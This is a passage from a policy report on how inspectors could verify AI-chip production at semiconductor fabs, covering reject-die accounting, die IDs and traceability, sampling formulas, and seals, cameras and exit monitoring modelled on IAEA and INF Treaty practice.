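Many rejected dies are clearly recoverable under the IAEA's economic test. A die that narrowly misses its speed target needs only another test at a lower speed, while a new one takes about three months to make. Such a die is closer to what the IAEA calls scrap, which is recyclable material that a plant has rejected from its process. A slow die resembles clean scrap, which can go straight back into the process. A die with one faulty core resembles dirty scrap, which may need treatment first, because staff must switch off the core before selling the die.

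Mixing good dies with bad ones does not make them hard to recover either, because an electrical test can find one good die among a thousand bad ones. Plutonium spread thinly through concrete, by contrast, is expensive to extract.

Selling partly faulty dies is normal practice. Nvidia's specifications list 144 processing blocks on the full die of the H100, an AI processor launched in 2022. The main server version uses 132 of them, and the plug-in card uses 114. A die with a few faulty blocks can therefore still be used in the main server version, and one with more faults can be used in the cheaper card.

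Chinese designers have a strong incentive to do the same because their yields are so low. Tom's Hardware notes that some of Cambricon's rejects could go into lower-power or lesser products.

A rough calculation shows how many usable dies a reject store might contain. Take the 665 mm² die from the yield examples, which has 0.918 defects on average. Suppose that identical cores fill 60 per cent of its area, and that a lesser model can work with up to two faulty cores. In the Poisson model:

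- **No defects anywhere:** e^(−0.918) = 40 per cent, or 32 dies of 80
- **No defects outside the cores:** e^(−0.367) = 69 per cent
- **No more than two defects in the cores:** 98 per cent
- **Usable in at least the lesser model:** 0.69 × 0.98 = 68 per cent, or 54 dies of 80

If the operator counts only perfect dies as good, 22 of the 48 rejects on each wafer, or about 450,000 dies a month, could still work in the lesser model. The real number could be much lower, because the design may not allow staff to switch off cores, or the declared yield may already include dies for cheaper models.

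Inspectors therefore need each test to sort dies into at least three categories: full grade, lower grade and reject. When a die moves between grades, one account should decrease and another should increase by the same amount, as when staff split a lot of wafers. Otherwise, an operator could switch off a few cores and move an AI processor into a category that nobody counts. Inspectors should also confirm that the change is permanent, because a core disabled by software can be re-enabled.

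### Rejects that reached the market

Studies of counterfeit electronics report that rejected chips leave plants and are sold. *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* (Guin, Huang and colleagues, 2014) describes two routes out of foundries, assembly plants and test sites. People there may make more chips than the designer ordered and sell the surplus. They may also knowingly sell defective chips, or thieves may steal those chips and sell them on the open market.

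It is unclear how often chips that failed their tests are sold. Sale, Song and Potkonjak list this among the dominant forms of counterfeiting, but Guin and colleagues attribute more than 80 per cent of incidents to used chips sold as new and chips with false markings, leaving less than 20 per cent for all others, including defective and surplus chips. These categories may overlap, because a seller can put false markings on a failed chip.

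The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2010) surveyed 387 companies and organisations in the American supply chain, of which 39 per cent had encountered counterfeit electronics between 2005 and 2008. Reported incidents rose from 3,868 to 9,356 a year over that period. It found that firms often assumed somebody else was testing the parts, and that many parts could not be traced to their source. Its totals cover all kinds of counterfeits, so the number of factory rejects can't be worked out from them.

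These studies show that the route exists, but none documents a large diversion of AI dies. Counterfeiters have to deceive a buyer, whereas a government that wanted hidden computing power could use the rejects itself, knowing their defects, so the rejects might never appear in counterfeit statistics.

### Disposing of rejects

A die is hard to find once it has left the plant, so the best place to control it is the reject store. Before staff cut up a wafer, they usually stick it to a sheet of tape in a frame. A machine later picks off the good dies and leaves the rejects in their original positions. Each frame is therefore a physical record of the wafer, which inspectors can compare with the test results.

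A disposal procedure could use these frames as follows:

1. **Retain.** The operator puts each frame in a sealed store as soon as the machine has removed the good dies. The ledger moves the rejects from the production account to a retained account.
2. **Identify.** Inspectors choose frames at random, read the wafer numbers and check that there is a die in every position listed as a reject.
3. **Re-test.** Staff test a random sample of rejects while the inspectors watch, using limits that both sides have agreed.
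4. **Destroy.** Staff crush the dies in front of the inspectors, who have kept the frames in view since checking them.
5. **Reconcile.** The inspectors compare the number destroyed with the number that entered the store and the number still there.

The third step gives inspectors their own version of D. If the operator declares a yield of 35 per cent instead of 40, as in the earlier example, 80,000 of the month's 1,040,000 declared rejects are good. If inspectors test 650 rejects and 50 of them work, the estimate is:

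**D = 1,040,000 × 50 / 650 = 80,000 good dies**

The sampling error would be about 21,000 either way at 95 per cent confidence. Inspectors would also have to allow for how often two honestly conducted tests normally disagree.

Re-testing finds only good dies that are still in the store. If the operator has swapped a good die for a dead one, the dead one will fail as expected and the re-test will miss the swap. The IAEA lists a similar concealment method, in which the operator replaces missing fuel with dummy assemblies. The best protection is to seal the frame before anyone can make the swap.

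The last step is to balance the account for the reject store. If the store held 300,000 rejects at the start of the month, received 960,000, sent 900,000 for destruction, returned 20,000 for sale at a lower grade and gave 500 to the laboratory, it should now hold 339,500. Under the nuclear rules for retained waste, an operator must return the material to the main account at the figure originally recorded before reprocessing or moving it, and must enter any new measurement separately. In a fab, a box recorded as 1,000 rejects but found to contain 990 would first return to the main account as 1,000, so the shortfall of ten would show in the records.

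Destroying a die is easier than turning nuclear waste into glass. A crack across the die will usually ruin it, though the ink dot that marks a reject leaves its circuits intact. A month's 960,000 rejects would weigh a little over a tonne at full wafer thickness, a modest load for an industrial crusher.

Owners may object that a rejected die still contains their complete design. Guin and colleagues list reverse engineering as one way to clone a chip, and a die with one bad core is almost as useful for that as a perfect one. The fab's customer usually owns the design, so both companies would have to agree to the procedure. They would find it easier to accept if the dies never left the site, only the operator's staff handled them, and inspectors saw only the count and the pass or fail results. Grinding the dies to powder would protect the design better than cracking them, so the owner would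 also have a reason to support destruction.

Engineers would still want some rejects to find faults, and sales staff might want to keep dies that a future product could use. The operator could withdraw these dies from the store if the ledger recorded each one.

### Storage until the chips are obsolete

Baker discusses the disposal of finished AI chips in an appendix that describes a possible inspection system without recommending it. An owner could falsely report that it had melted its chips, so inspectors would watch the destruction and leave surveillance equipment in place. As an alternative, Baker suggests requiring owners to store chips long enough that they are unusable or obsolete by the time of disposal.

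Storing rejects would let owners put off handing them over or destroying them, and would take up a manageable amount of space. If each frame takes up 1.6 litres, the example fab's 20,000 frames a month would fill about one 20-foot shipping container a month, or about 36 over three years.

Guarding the rejects would be a bigger burden. Finch and Smith, in *Reducing Safeguards Accounting and Verification Efforts on Retained Wastes*, say the IAEA's resources are already strained and expect the amount of nuclear waste to grow. They are developing a tool to forecast how much waste will need safeguards. A fab's store of rejects would grow much faster, by almost a million items a month.

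Old dies could also take a long time to become obsolete, because they remain valuable to a buyer who cannot get new ones. Chinese companies, for example, still build their leading AI processors on 7 nm-class lines because export controls limit their alternatives.

Stored rejects would also give a government a reserve if it decided to leave the agreement. On the earlier assumptions, three years of storage would leave about 16 million dies that could work in a lower-end chip, and the government would need only packaging and memory to use them. It would be safer to destroy rejects every month or two, once inspectors had sampled them, and to store for longer only the few that the owner had a specific reason to keep.

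## Serial numbers, production records and random checks

After the good dies leave the fab, they are packaged, mounted on circuit boards and installed in servers. A count at the fab's exit can't show whether a processor found later in a data centre is one that the fab declared, so inspectors need to tell individual dies apart. Chip makers already number wafers and dies, mainly so that engineers can trace a failed chip to the production step that caused the fault.

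### Numbers on wafers and dies

The wafer has its own number. SEMI's *Specification for Back Surface Marking of Double-Side Polished Wafers* (1997), known as SEMI T7, describes how to mark this number on the back of a 300 mm wafer as a small rectangle of machine-readable dots. SEMI assumes that a laser makes the dots one at a time. The code includes error correction, so a scanner can recover the number even if some dots are damaged. The standard covers both blank and patterned wafers, so one number could in principle follow a wafer from its supplier to the end of the production line.

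Packaging plants usually remove the mark when they grind the back of a wafer to thin it before cutting. From then on, identifying a die depends on records. A second standard, SEMI E142, defines a format for substrate maps, which show where each die sat on its wafer and where it went next. Huntley's *Traceability and Security across the Supply Chain* explains that the same format can describe a wafer, a package with several dies or a finished circuit board. A plant can use the format to link every part it ships to the parts it received from suppliers.

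SEMI's *Specification for Single Device Traceability for the Supply Chain* (SEMI T23, 2019) sets minimum requirements for an ID that stays with a device from manufacture to the final product. Companies can choose the type of ID, such as a code printed on the package or a number stored in the silicon.

An electronic chip ID, or ECID, is a number stored in the silicon. The engineering association IEEE (2013) added a standard way of reading it to IEEE 1149.1, its standard for the test connections on chips. According to IEEE-USA InSight, the ECID can identify the plant, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer, and a reading tool costs under $250. Law, in *Sidense and Intellitech collaborate on electronic chip IDs*, describes a commercial design that also records the die's speed grade and whether it passed its test. The factory can write these details during the wafer probe test and then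 lock the memory.

Some chips have carried a simpler form of this information. Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers* describes a 64-bit number that holds a die's lot, wafer and coordinates. Six bits give the wafer number, which is enough for 64 wafers, though a lot normally has 25.

All four standards are voluntary. Even a company that follows IEEE 1149.1 can leave out the ECID, because the feature is optional. The chair of the group that wrote the standard predicted in 2013 that most digital chips would have an ECID within about five years of the standard gaining a foothold, but he also ran a company that sold test technology. IEEE moved the standard to inactive status in March 2024, as it does with standards that go ten years without a revision. Engineers have had permission since June 2022 to write its replacement, IEEE's *Standard for Test Access Port and Boundary-Scan Architecture*.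 Chips that already have an ECID still work. An inspection agreement would need to make the ID compulsory and specify its contents.

### What AI chips carry

Huawei's AI chips have IDs that software can read. The *Interface List* in the company's driver manual for the Atlas 350, a card with its Ascend 950 processor, includes a command for reading the die ID. Huawei's *aclrtDeviceGetUuid* describes another command that returns a unique ID for each device and works on the Atlas 350 and two earlier product families. Server-management software can also read the die ID of chips from HiSilicon, Huawei's design arm, according to openUBMC's *Get Chip DIEID Info* (2025).

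None of this shows that the serial number identifies the wafer a chip came from and its position on that wafer. If it does, inspectors can read the number from a chip and ask the fab for that wafer's records. If the number is random, they can link it to a wafer only through a database that Huawei or its fab controls.

The position is similar for NVIDIA, the leading American designer of AI chips. Its management tool lists each processor by a unique ID. NVIDIA warns that several processors on the same board may share a board serial number, so inspectors who counted these numbers could undercount chips. NVIDIA's *System ECID Information* describes a readable 512-bit ECID for the company's automotive chips, not its data-centre processors.

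Inspectors should not rely on an ID reported by the owner's software, because the owner could alter the software. Cankaya points out in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that an ECID that follows the IEEE standard can also be read through four or five test pins on the circuit board, without opening the package. The factory usually stores the number by blowing tiny fuses, which nobody can reset electrically. An attacker could spoil the number by blowing more fuses, but changing it to a chosen value would mean opening the package and rebuilding part of the circuit with an ion beam, which would be impractical for thousands of chips. The fab itself could much more easily write a false number in the first place.

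### From a packaged chip back to its wafer

Suppose inspectors visit a data centre and choose a processor with two dies. They read both IDs, and one of them gives lot 4107, wafer 12, column 5, row 7. They could then work backwards:

1. The packaging plant's assembly record should show both dies in this package.
2. Its receiving record should show when wafer 12 arrived, and the fab's shipping record should show it leaving shortly before.
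3. The probe-test map should show that the die at column 5, row 7 passed.
4. The fab's tracking software should show when lot 4107 started and that nobody scrapped wafer 12.

Each step can reveal a different false claim. A wafer that the fab recorded as scrap should not have produced a working processor. A die said to come from row 14 can't be genuine if the wafer has only 12 rows.

The test map is particularly useful for checking declared yield. In the earlier example, an operator declared a die yield of 35 per cent instead of 40 and hid 80,000 of the month's 640,000 good dies. Those dies still have their IDs, and each ID points to a position that the fab recorded as a reject. If the operator sold them alongside the declared dies, one in eight of the dies sold would contradict the records. Inspectors who read 23 dies at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. However,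 a sensible operator would keep the hidden dies out of any data centre that inspectors might visit.

The operator could also give a hidden die the same ID as a declared one. Its records would then look correct, and inspectors would notice only if they read both copies. But if there were 80,000 such pairs and inspectors read a random 1 per cent of all the dies, they would expect to read both copies of about eight pairs. To spot the duplicates, they would need to keep every ID they read and compare each new one with all the earlier ones. This works only if both copies are in places inspectors can visit.

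### Dies as shipments

The transfer of chips from a fab to a packaging plant closely resembles the transfer of material between nuclear plants. The IAEA uses the term "shipper/receiver difference" for the gap between the amount one plant reports sending and the amount the next plant measures. If a fuel plant ships a drum labeled as 100 kg of uranium powder and the receiver measures 95 kg, the difference is 5 kg.

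A fab usually sends whole wafers with their test maps, and the packaging plant picks out the good dies. A consignment of 400 wafers, with 80 dies on each and a 40 per cent yield, might produce these figures:

| | Sent, according to the fab | Received, according to the packaging plant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Dies | 32,000 | 32,000 | 0 |
| Good dies | 12,800 | 12,776 | 24 |

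A nuclear inspector would first ask whether measurement error could explain the difference. Somebody could take material between two plants and hope the loss looks like an inaccurate reading, which the IAEA calls "diversion into SRD" (shipper/receiver difference). Measurement error can't explain missing dies, because each of the 24 has a wafer number and a position. The packaging plant should be able to say, for instance, that a machine cracked nine of them, and show the pieces.

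Small differences also add up. The example fab finishes 20,000 wafers a month, or 50 such consignments, so a difference of 24 dies in each would come to 1,200 dies a month. The IAEA keeps a running total of shipper/receiver differences for the same reason.

The receiver has to make its own count. If the packaging plant copies the fab's map into its database, the difference between the two records will always be zero. The plant's picking machine logs the positions it has emptied, which is better evidence, and inspectors can check the log against the gaps left on the tape. A tester at the end of the packaging line already connects to every finished processor, so it could read the IDs at little extra cost.

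A fab and a packaging plant could both report plausible but false counts if the same company or government has influence over them. In China, Huawei is the customer of both, and in Taiwan, TSMC packages many of its own wafers. Inspectors would therefore have to check samples at both plants themselves.

Later handovers, to server makers and data centres, are harder to follow. SEMI started work on a standard for recording who has held each part, but Huntley reports that it decided to build agreement in the industry first. Zhang and Guin (2019) propose that each company add a digital signature to the chip's ID when it passes the chip on. Cankaya cites this as a way to trace a chip from the fab to where it is used. The last valid signature would show who had a missing chip, provided nobody had signed for chips they never received.

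### How many dies to check

Inspectors can't read every ID, so they have to sample. The IAEA uses this formula to decide how many items to check:

**n = N(1 − β^(1/D))**

N is the number of items on the list, D is the number of missing or false items that inspectors want to be able to detect, and β is the chance they accept of finding none of them. The answer, n, is rounded up.

Each missing die has a 1 − n/N chance of being left out of the sample. The inspectors find nothing only if all D missing dies are left out, which has a probability of about (1 − n/N)^D. Setting that equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

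Take a list of 100,000 declared dies, and suppose inspectors want a 95 per cent chance of detection, so β is 0.05:

- **1,000 dies missing:** 100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/1,000)) = 299.1, so they check 300
- **10 dies missing:** 100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10)) = 25,886.6, so they check 25,887

If it takes two minutes to find a die and read its ID, the first sample of 300 dies takes ten hours and the second takes about 860 hours. The first sample would give inspectors only a 3 per cent chance of noticing that ten dies were missing.

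The IAEA commonly works with detection probabilities of 20, 50 and 90 per cent, which it calls low, medium and high. For the same list of 100,000 dies, these require:

| Dies missing | 20% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 | 70 | 230 | 300 |
| 100 | 223 | 691 | 2,277 | 2,952 |
| 10 | 2,207 | 6,697 | 20,568 | 25,887 |

The number of checks needed depends much more on the share of dies missing than on the length of the list. If 10,000 dies were missing from a list of a million, 300 checks would still be enough. Random checks are therefore a good way to catch large diversions from a large fab, but a poor way to find a few dozen missing dies. For plutonium, the IAEA derives D from the amount it wants to detect. If the target is 8 kg and each can holds 2 kg, someone would have to empty at least four cans to take that much, so D is 4. Chip inspectors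 would need an equivalent target before they could use the formula.

The sample must also be spread out. Suppose the 100,000 dies are in 1,000 trays of 100, and somebody has taken ten whole trays. Inspectors who check every die in three trays make 300 checks but have only a 3 per cent chance of choosing a missing tray. If they check one die in each of 300 trays, the chance rises to 97 per cent. The IAEA has a separate two-stage method for items that come in containers.

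These figures hold only if inspectors recognise every false item they check. They will notice an empty slot, but a dead die in place of a good one looks normal. If they catch only half of such substitutes, inspectors making 300 checks will detect the loss of 1,000 dies 78 per cent of the time instead of 95. As with the copied test results, the operator must hand over the complete list before the inspectors choose their sample.

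### Fixing the record in advance

Sampling compares dies with a list, so inspectors need to know that nobody has changed the list since production. Cankaya proposes a way for TSMC to guarantee this without revealing its contents. The method would work as follows:

1. TSMC compiles a list of the IDs it has burned into a batch of dies.
2. It runs each ID through a hash function, a calculation that turns any data into a short code. Changing one digit of the ID produces a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly find another ID with the same code.
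3. It joins the codes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one code is left. The structure is called a Merkle tree, and the final code is its root.
4. It publishes the root and keeps the IDs private.
5. If a dispute arises later, TSMC shows an inspector one ID and the few codes needed to recalculate the root. If the result matches the published root, the ID was on the original list.

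For a batch of a million dies, the last step requires only 20 codes, because 20 rounds of pairing reduce a million to one. Web browsers already use the same structure to check the public logs of certificates that identify websites. TSMC would probably have to add a secret random number to each ID before hashing it, because IDs built from lot numbers and coordinates are easy to guess, and an inspector could otherwise test guesses against the neighbouring codes.

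Cankaya is mainly worried about insiders. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of secrets about its 2 nm process. Someone with similar access might also help smugglers by deleting chips from a production database. Once TSMC had published the root, a list with any deletions would no longer match it. Cankaya wants publication to start soon, because a record that predates a dispute is more credible than one that appears during it.

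The proposal assumes that TSMC has a suitable record. The title of Cankaya's article says that it "most definitely" does, but Cankaya infers this from normal industry practice and doesn't document TSMC's archive. The inference is reasonable, since a company that tests every die has good reason to keep the results.

A root also doesn't reveal how many IDs it covers. That protects TSMC's sales figures, but inspectors enforcing a production limit would need to know the total. They would have to see the full list, which Cankaya would allow for those with security clearance.

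The greater weakness is that TSMC's list could have been false from the start. If a fab leaves 16,000 dies off the list, the hash calculation still works, and the root will always match the incomplete list. Cankaya acknowledges this in a footnote but considers the scenario contrived, because a government would have had to arrange secret production at TSMC before it had much reason to, and without anybody noticing or talking.

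That is a fair answer for chips TSMC has already made. It is much less convincing for SMIC under a future agreement, because China's government would know about the limit and could order the omission from the start. Publishing the root would still have some value, because if an unlisted processor later turned up, SMIC could not add it to the old list and claim a clerical delay. An operator who wanted to cheat would have to decide which chips to hide before knowing what inspectors would find.

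### Chips that need a key

Some engineers have tried to prevent unrecorded production instead of detecting it. They usually worry that foundries, which are fabs that make chips for other companies, will sell surplus chips. Chip metering lets the designer control how many chips work. In passive metering, each chip has an ID that the designer can check against a register. Active metering also locks the chip.

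Alkabani and Koushanfar described an active scheme in 2007. The designer adds circuitry that makes each chip start up in one of many useless states, determined by tiny manufacturing differences between chips. The foundry reads the state and sends it to the designer, who alone knows the sequence of inputs that leads from there to normal operation. One chip's sequence won't unlock another chip. If the designer orders 100,000 chips and the foundry makes 110,000, the extra 10,000 stay locked.

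The secure split test, which Contreras, Rahman and Tehranipoor proposed in 2013, applies a similar idea to testing. Each chip scrambles its test results so that only the designer can interpret them. The foundry runs the tests and sends the results to the designer, who decides which dies have passed. The packaging plant tests the chips again after assembly, and the designer then supplies keys for the good ones. This stops the foundry from selling both rejects and surplus chips.

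Both methods assume that the designer wants to limit production. If Huawei and SMIC agreed to make secret processors, Huawei could issue extra keys and leave them out of its accounts, or remove the lock from the design. The methods would not have kept TSMC-made dies from Huawei either, because the customer TSMC made them for was acting on Huawei's behalf.

Inspectors could take over the designer's role and issue the keys themselves. Every working processor would then need a key from them, so they could count working chips by counting keys. With a split test, they would also learn the die yield without relying on the operator's verdict. But they would have to be sure that every wafer carried the lock, because an operator could order a second set of photomasks without it and use them on unrecorded wafers. Huawei would also surely resist letting foreign inspectors decide whether its processors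 worked.

### Chips with no number

These record checks miss chips that were never listed, just as a wafer count misses unlisted wafers if it only confirms the operator's list. If the example fab secretly made 500 wafers a month, they would yield 16,000 good dies a month, whose IDs could be blank or invented.

To find unlisted processors, inspectors have to pick chips and check them against the list. If 5 per cent of the processors in the data centres they can visit are unlisted, checking 59 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. This method can't find processors in secret data centres, because inspectors can't sample them.

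Inspectors can sometimes estimate total production from serial numbers, even without a list. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated how many tanks Germany was making from the serial numbers on captured tanks. If a fab numbers its lots in order, and the highest lot number among 20 randomly chosen dies is 760, the best estimate of the total is 760 × 21/20 − 1, or 797 lots. The example fab starts 800 lots a month, so this would fit its declaration. But the estimate could easily be wrong by 40 lots, and 500 hidden wafers would make up only 20 lots. The operator could also number the hidden lots in a separate series, or give every lot a random number.

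## Watching wafers between counts: seals, cameras and machine records

If inspectors count 60,300 wafers in a fab on Monday and go home, they can't say on Tuesday whether the same wafers are still there. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem, because they can't measure a plant's fuel every day. Between visits they try to preserve continuity of knowledge, which is unbroken assurance that nobody has moved, replaced or altered an item since they verified it. Scher and Thiergart suggest the same approach for data centres, where inspectors would count the AI chips once and then use cameras to check that none leave.

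### How the IAEA protects a count

The IAEA's glossary divides the tools into containment and surveillance. Containment means walls, lids and containers that nobody can get through unnoticed. Surveillance means observation by inspectors or recording devices. Both supplement accounting and save inspectors from remeasuring the same material at every visit.

Anyone can cut a seal in seconds, but it should be very hard to close it again without leaving a trace. The traditional IAEA seal is a small metal cup that encloses the two ends of a wire loop. Staff photograph the random scratches inside the cup before using it. An inspector later cuts the seal off and sends it to Vienna, where staff compare the scratches with the photograph. The agency is replacing this design with a coin-sized seal that inspectors can check on the spot with a handheld device.

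Other seals use a loop of optical fibres. In one design, closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, so light shining through the rest forms a pattern that is almost impossible to copy. Electronic seals monitor a fibre loop continuously and record the time of every opening and closing. They suit a store that staff use regularly because inspectors can compare each opening with the operator's log, whereas a metal seal can show only that somebody opened the store at some point.

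Inspectors also have to examine whatever the seal is attached to, because an intact seal is useless if the box has a hole in the back.

The IAEA has reported using more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals worldwide. Its newer cameras have tamper-indicating housings and long-life batteries that keep them recording if somebody cuts the power. Many devices also transmit their status regularly, so the agency can notice a failure before its next visit.

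The IAEA normally uses two systems for material that is difficult to measure again, such as spent fuel in a closed cask. If each misses tampering one time in 20 and their failures are unrelated, both will miss it one time in 400. Two cameras on the same power cable would not give that protection, because one power failure could disable both.

A broken seal doesn't prove theft, since staff may have broken it by accident or in an emergency. The IAEA settles the question by verifying the material itself. This works only if inspectors can still reach the material and know what they should find.

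### What the IAEA lost in Iran

Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran let the IAEA monitor the workshops where it made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes continuous monitoring of the equipment that produced two centrifuge parts, rotor tubes and bellows. This is a useful precedent for a fab because inspectors monitored production machines making parts that contained no nuclear material.

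Iran stopped implementing the agreement altogether in February 2021, and in June 2022 it removed all the cameras and monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed under it. The agency lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. It says it cannot restore this knowledge. Inspectors could still count the centrifuges in a declared hall, but they couldn't tell how many others Iran had built and put elsewhere.

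A second loss followed in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons, and Iran then suspended cooperation. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent when the attacks began. That is more than ten significant quantities, based on the IAEA's planning figure of 25 kg of uranium-235 per weapon.

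Inspectors could settle much of the uncertainty about the uranium by measuring it again, but they have not been able to do so:

- Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported on 19 November that Iran still had not let inspectors into those sites or said what had happened to the highly enriched uranium. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station.
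- According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency doesn't know the exact location of another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began.
- Iran says talks on monitoring cannot proceed while the United States threatens further attacks, as Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reports. Nuclear sites were also hit in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

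The IAEA (2026) warned that the longer it goes without verifying the declared material, the greater the risk that it cannot rule out diversion.

A fab could suffer both kinds of loss. If a camera in the blank-wafer store fails overnight, inspectors can recount the store. If the cameras on the production line are off for months, a recount won't reveal chips that the fab made and shipped in the meantime. Inspectors could only use the fab's capacity to estimate the most it could have made. If the example fab went unmonitored for a month and claimed to have stood idle, it could have started as many as 20,000 wafers, enough for 640,000 good dies.

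### Where seals and cameras fit in a fab

Seals work best on things that staff rarely need to touch:

| Item or place | Suitable tools | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve stock of blank wafers | Seals on pallets or cabinets, camera at the door | Uninspected suppliers |
| Finished dies awaiting packaging | Electronic seal and camera | Frequent withdrawals |
| Masks not in use | Seal on each mask's case | Duplicate masks |
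| Idle machines | Seal on the wafer-loading door | Maintenance |
| Lots on long hold | Seal on the pod | Engineers may need samples |
| Lots in production | Wafer counters on the machines | Pods open too often to seal |

The blank-wafer store could keep a week's supply open, about 4,700 production wafers in the example fab, and the rest under seal. At each visit, inspectors would then have to recount only the open stock and any pallets whose seals had been broken.

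Finished dies are a good candidate for both an electronic seal on the cabinet and a camera with its own power supply, because they are slow to recheck. Reading the number on a die takes minutes, and testing whether somebody has swapped it for a dead one takes longer. With both systems in place, a single fault would be less likely to force inspectors to test the whole stock again.

Sealing masks is attractive because the fab can't make a chip without the full set. A 7 nm design made without EUV needs at least 80 masks, and locking up a few of the most difficult ones would stop production of that design. However, fabs may keep spares, and a mask shop can make more from the same design files, so inspectors would also need to account for the masks the shop produced. Sealing wouldn't help with a product that the fab makes every day.

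An idle lithography scanner may need power to keep its optics at a steady temperature, so inspectors should seal the door where wafers enter rather than the power switch. They could also run a seal between the scanner and the building so that the owner can't move it to another fab unnoticed, as the IAEA sometimes does between a spent-fuel container and an immovable object.

Sealing pods in production is impractical. The example fab starts 800 lots a month. If each lot's pod opens at 500 steps, staff would have to replace 400,000 seals a month, or about 13,000 a day. One fab would use up the IAEA's 23,000 seals in less than two days. Reusable electronic seals would avoid the replacement but would record about 13,000 legitimate openings a day, and inspectors would have to find any improper ones among them. Counting the wafers as machines unload them would be easier.

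Inspectors' equipment must not damage the wafers. A cooling fan can blow particles into the air, and some glues and plastics give off vapours that spoil the light-sensitive coating. Traces of copper from a wire can ruin transistors. Lithography areas use yellow light because the coating reacts to blue and ultraviolet, so cameras there can't use ordinary white lamps. Scanners align patterns to within a few nanometres, and even slight vibration can blur or shift the patterns, so a camera with a motor should always be mounted on the building rather than on the machine.

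Placing the camera outside the cleanroom, behind a window, avoids many of these problems. Inspectors could fit the remaining devices during scheduled maintenance. An unscheduled stop would be expensive. The example fab finishes about 28 wafers an hour, so losing an hour's output from the whole line would mean losing about 900 good dies.

### Guarding the exits

Inspectors could also stay outside the production area and check everything that leaves. The best-known precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Each side could station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's factories. American inspectors went to Votkinsk, near the Urals, where a plant had assembled the SS-20 missile, and Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where a plant had made rocket motors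 for the Pershing II. The inspection posts operated under the treaty from 1988 to 2001.

The plant at Votkinsk was still making a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors could measure any vehicle large enough to carry an SS-20, X-ray missile canisters and have a few canisters opened each year. They also patrolled the perimeter to make sure missiles could not leave another way. This arrangement, known as portal monitoring, let them monitor what the factory shipped without access to the assembly halls.

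Baker counts the INF inspection system among the strongest in nuclear arms control, none of which has had a known major failure. But portal monitoring covers only the plant it surrounds. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty with a cruise missile, but the inspections had ended by then, and the missile was developed by a different company from the one at the monitored plant.

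An SS-20 missile was about 16 metres long and weighed around 37 tonnes. A 665 mm² die at full wafer thickness weighs 1.2 g. The 80,000 good dies that the example operator could hide each month by understating yield would weigh about 96 kg, and the bare silicon would take up 41 litres, about the capacity of a small suitcase. Staff could carry them out a few hundred at a time. An X-ray scanner might show the dies in a bag, but it could not easily distinguish AI processors from the fab's other products.

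Whole wafers are much harder to smuggle. They are 300 mm across and break easily, so they need a rigid carrier. Inspectors could ban wafer-cutting saws inside the perimeter, so that dies would normally leave only on whole wafers. The example fab's 20,000 finished wafers a month would fill 800 carriers, or about 27 a day. A small team could open each carrier in a clean cabinet and compare the wafer numbers with the shipping account. Someone could still smuggle out fragments of finished wafers.

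The perimeter would need to enclose every connected building, or inspectors would need another post on any bridge like SMIC's. They would also have to check the used test wafers that leave for polishing, which could outnumber the finished product wafers.

### Machine records as evidence of starts

A wafer with no entry in the fab's ledger still has to go through the machines. If the example fab secretly starts 500 wafers a month, the machines have to process 2.5 per cent more product wafers than the ledger shows. Inspectors could look for that extra work in six kinds of evidence:

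| Evidence | What it measures | Likely precision | Innocent explanation | Possible deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure counts | Wafers and areas exposed by each scanner | Exact | Rework, test wafers | Altered counter or log |
| Mask use | Exposures made with each mask | Exact | Rework, test wafers | Second mask with the same code |
| Photoresist | Litres of light-sensitive coating used | A few per cent | Flushing pipes, expired bottles | Using less per wafer |
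| Process gases | Weight or flow of gas | About 1% per meter | Cleaning machines, changed recipes | Unrecorded cylinders |
| Blank-wafer purchases | Wafers delivered | Exact at inspected suppliers | Growing reserves, test wafers | Uninspected supplier |
| Electricity | Power used by the whole site | Better than 1% | Weather, idle machines | Separate generator |

The precision figures for photoresist, gas and electricity are rough estimates of how precisely each quantity can be measured, not of how well it predicts the number of wafers.

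Exposure counts are the most direct check. A scanner prints a wafer one rectangle at a time. The largest rectangle is 26 by 33 mm, which fits only one 665 mm² die, so each wafer needs about 80 exposures per layer. With 80 layers, the example fab's 20,000 declared wafers pass through scanners 1.6 million times a month, and the 500 hidden wafers add 40,000 passes.

The operator could say that the extra passes were rework. If staff normally repeat 3 per cent of passes, or 48,000 a month, the operator would have to claim that the rate had risen to 5.5 per cent. Inspectors could not dismiss this claim without checking it, because a badly adjusted machine can suddenly increase rework.

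Inspectors can test the claim by checking how much the etching machines were used. Staff normally catch a misaligned pattern before they etch it, so genuine rework adds exposures and coating but very little etching. Hidden wafers, like declared ones, need etching after most exposures. If the scanners and etchers are both about 2.5 per cent busier than expected from the ledger, rework is a poor explanation for the extra use.

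Test wafers can account for extra work at either type of machine, but few of them go through the whole process. Inspectors could ask which tests each wafer was for and compare the answer with the wafer's number and route. An operator who disguised product wafers as test wafers would have to invent hundreds of plausible tests for each one.

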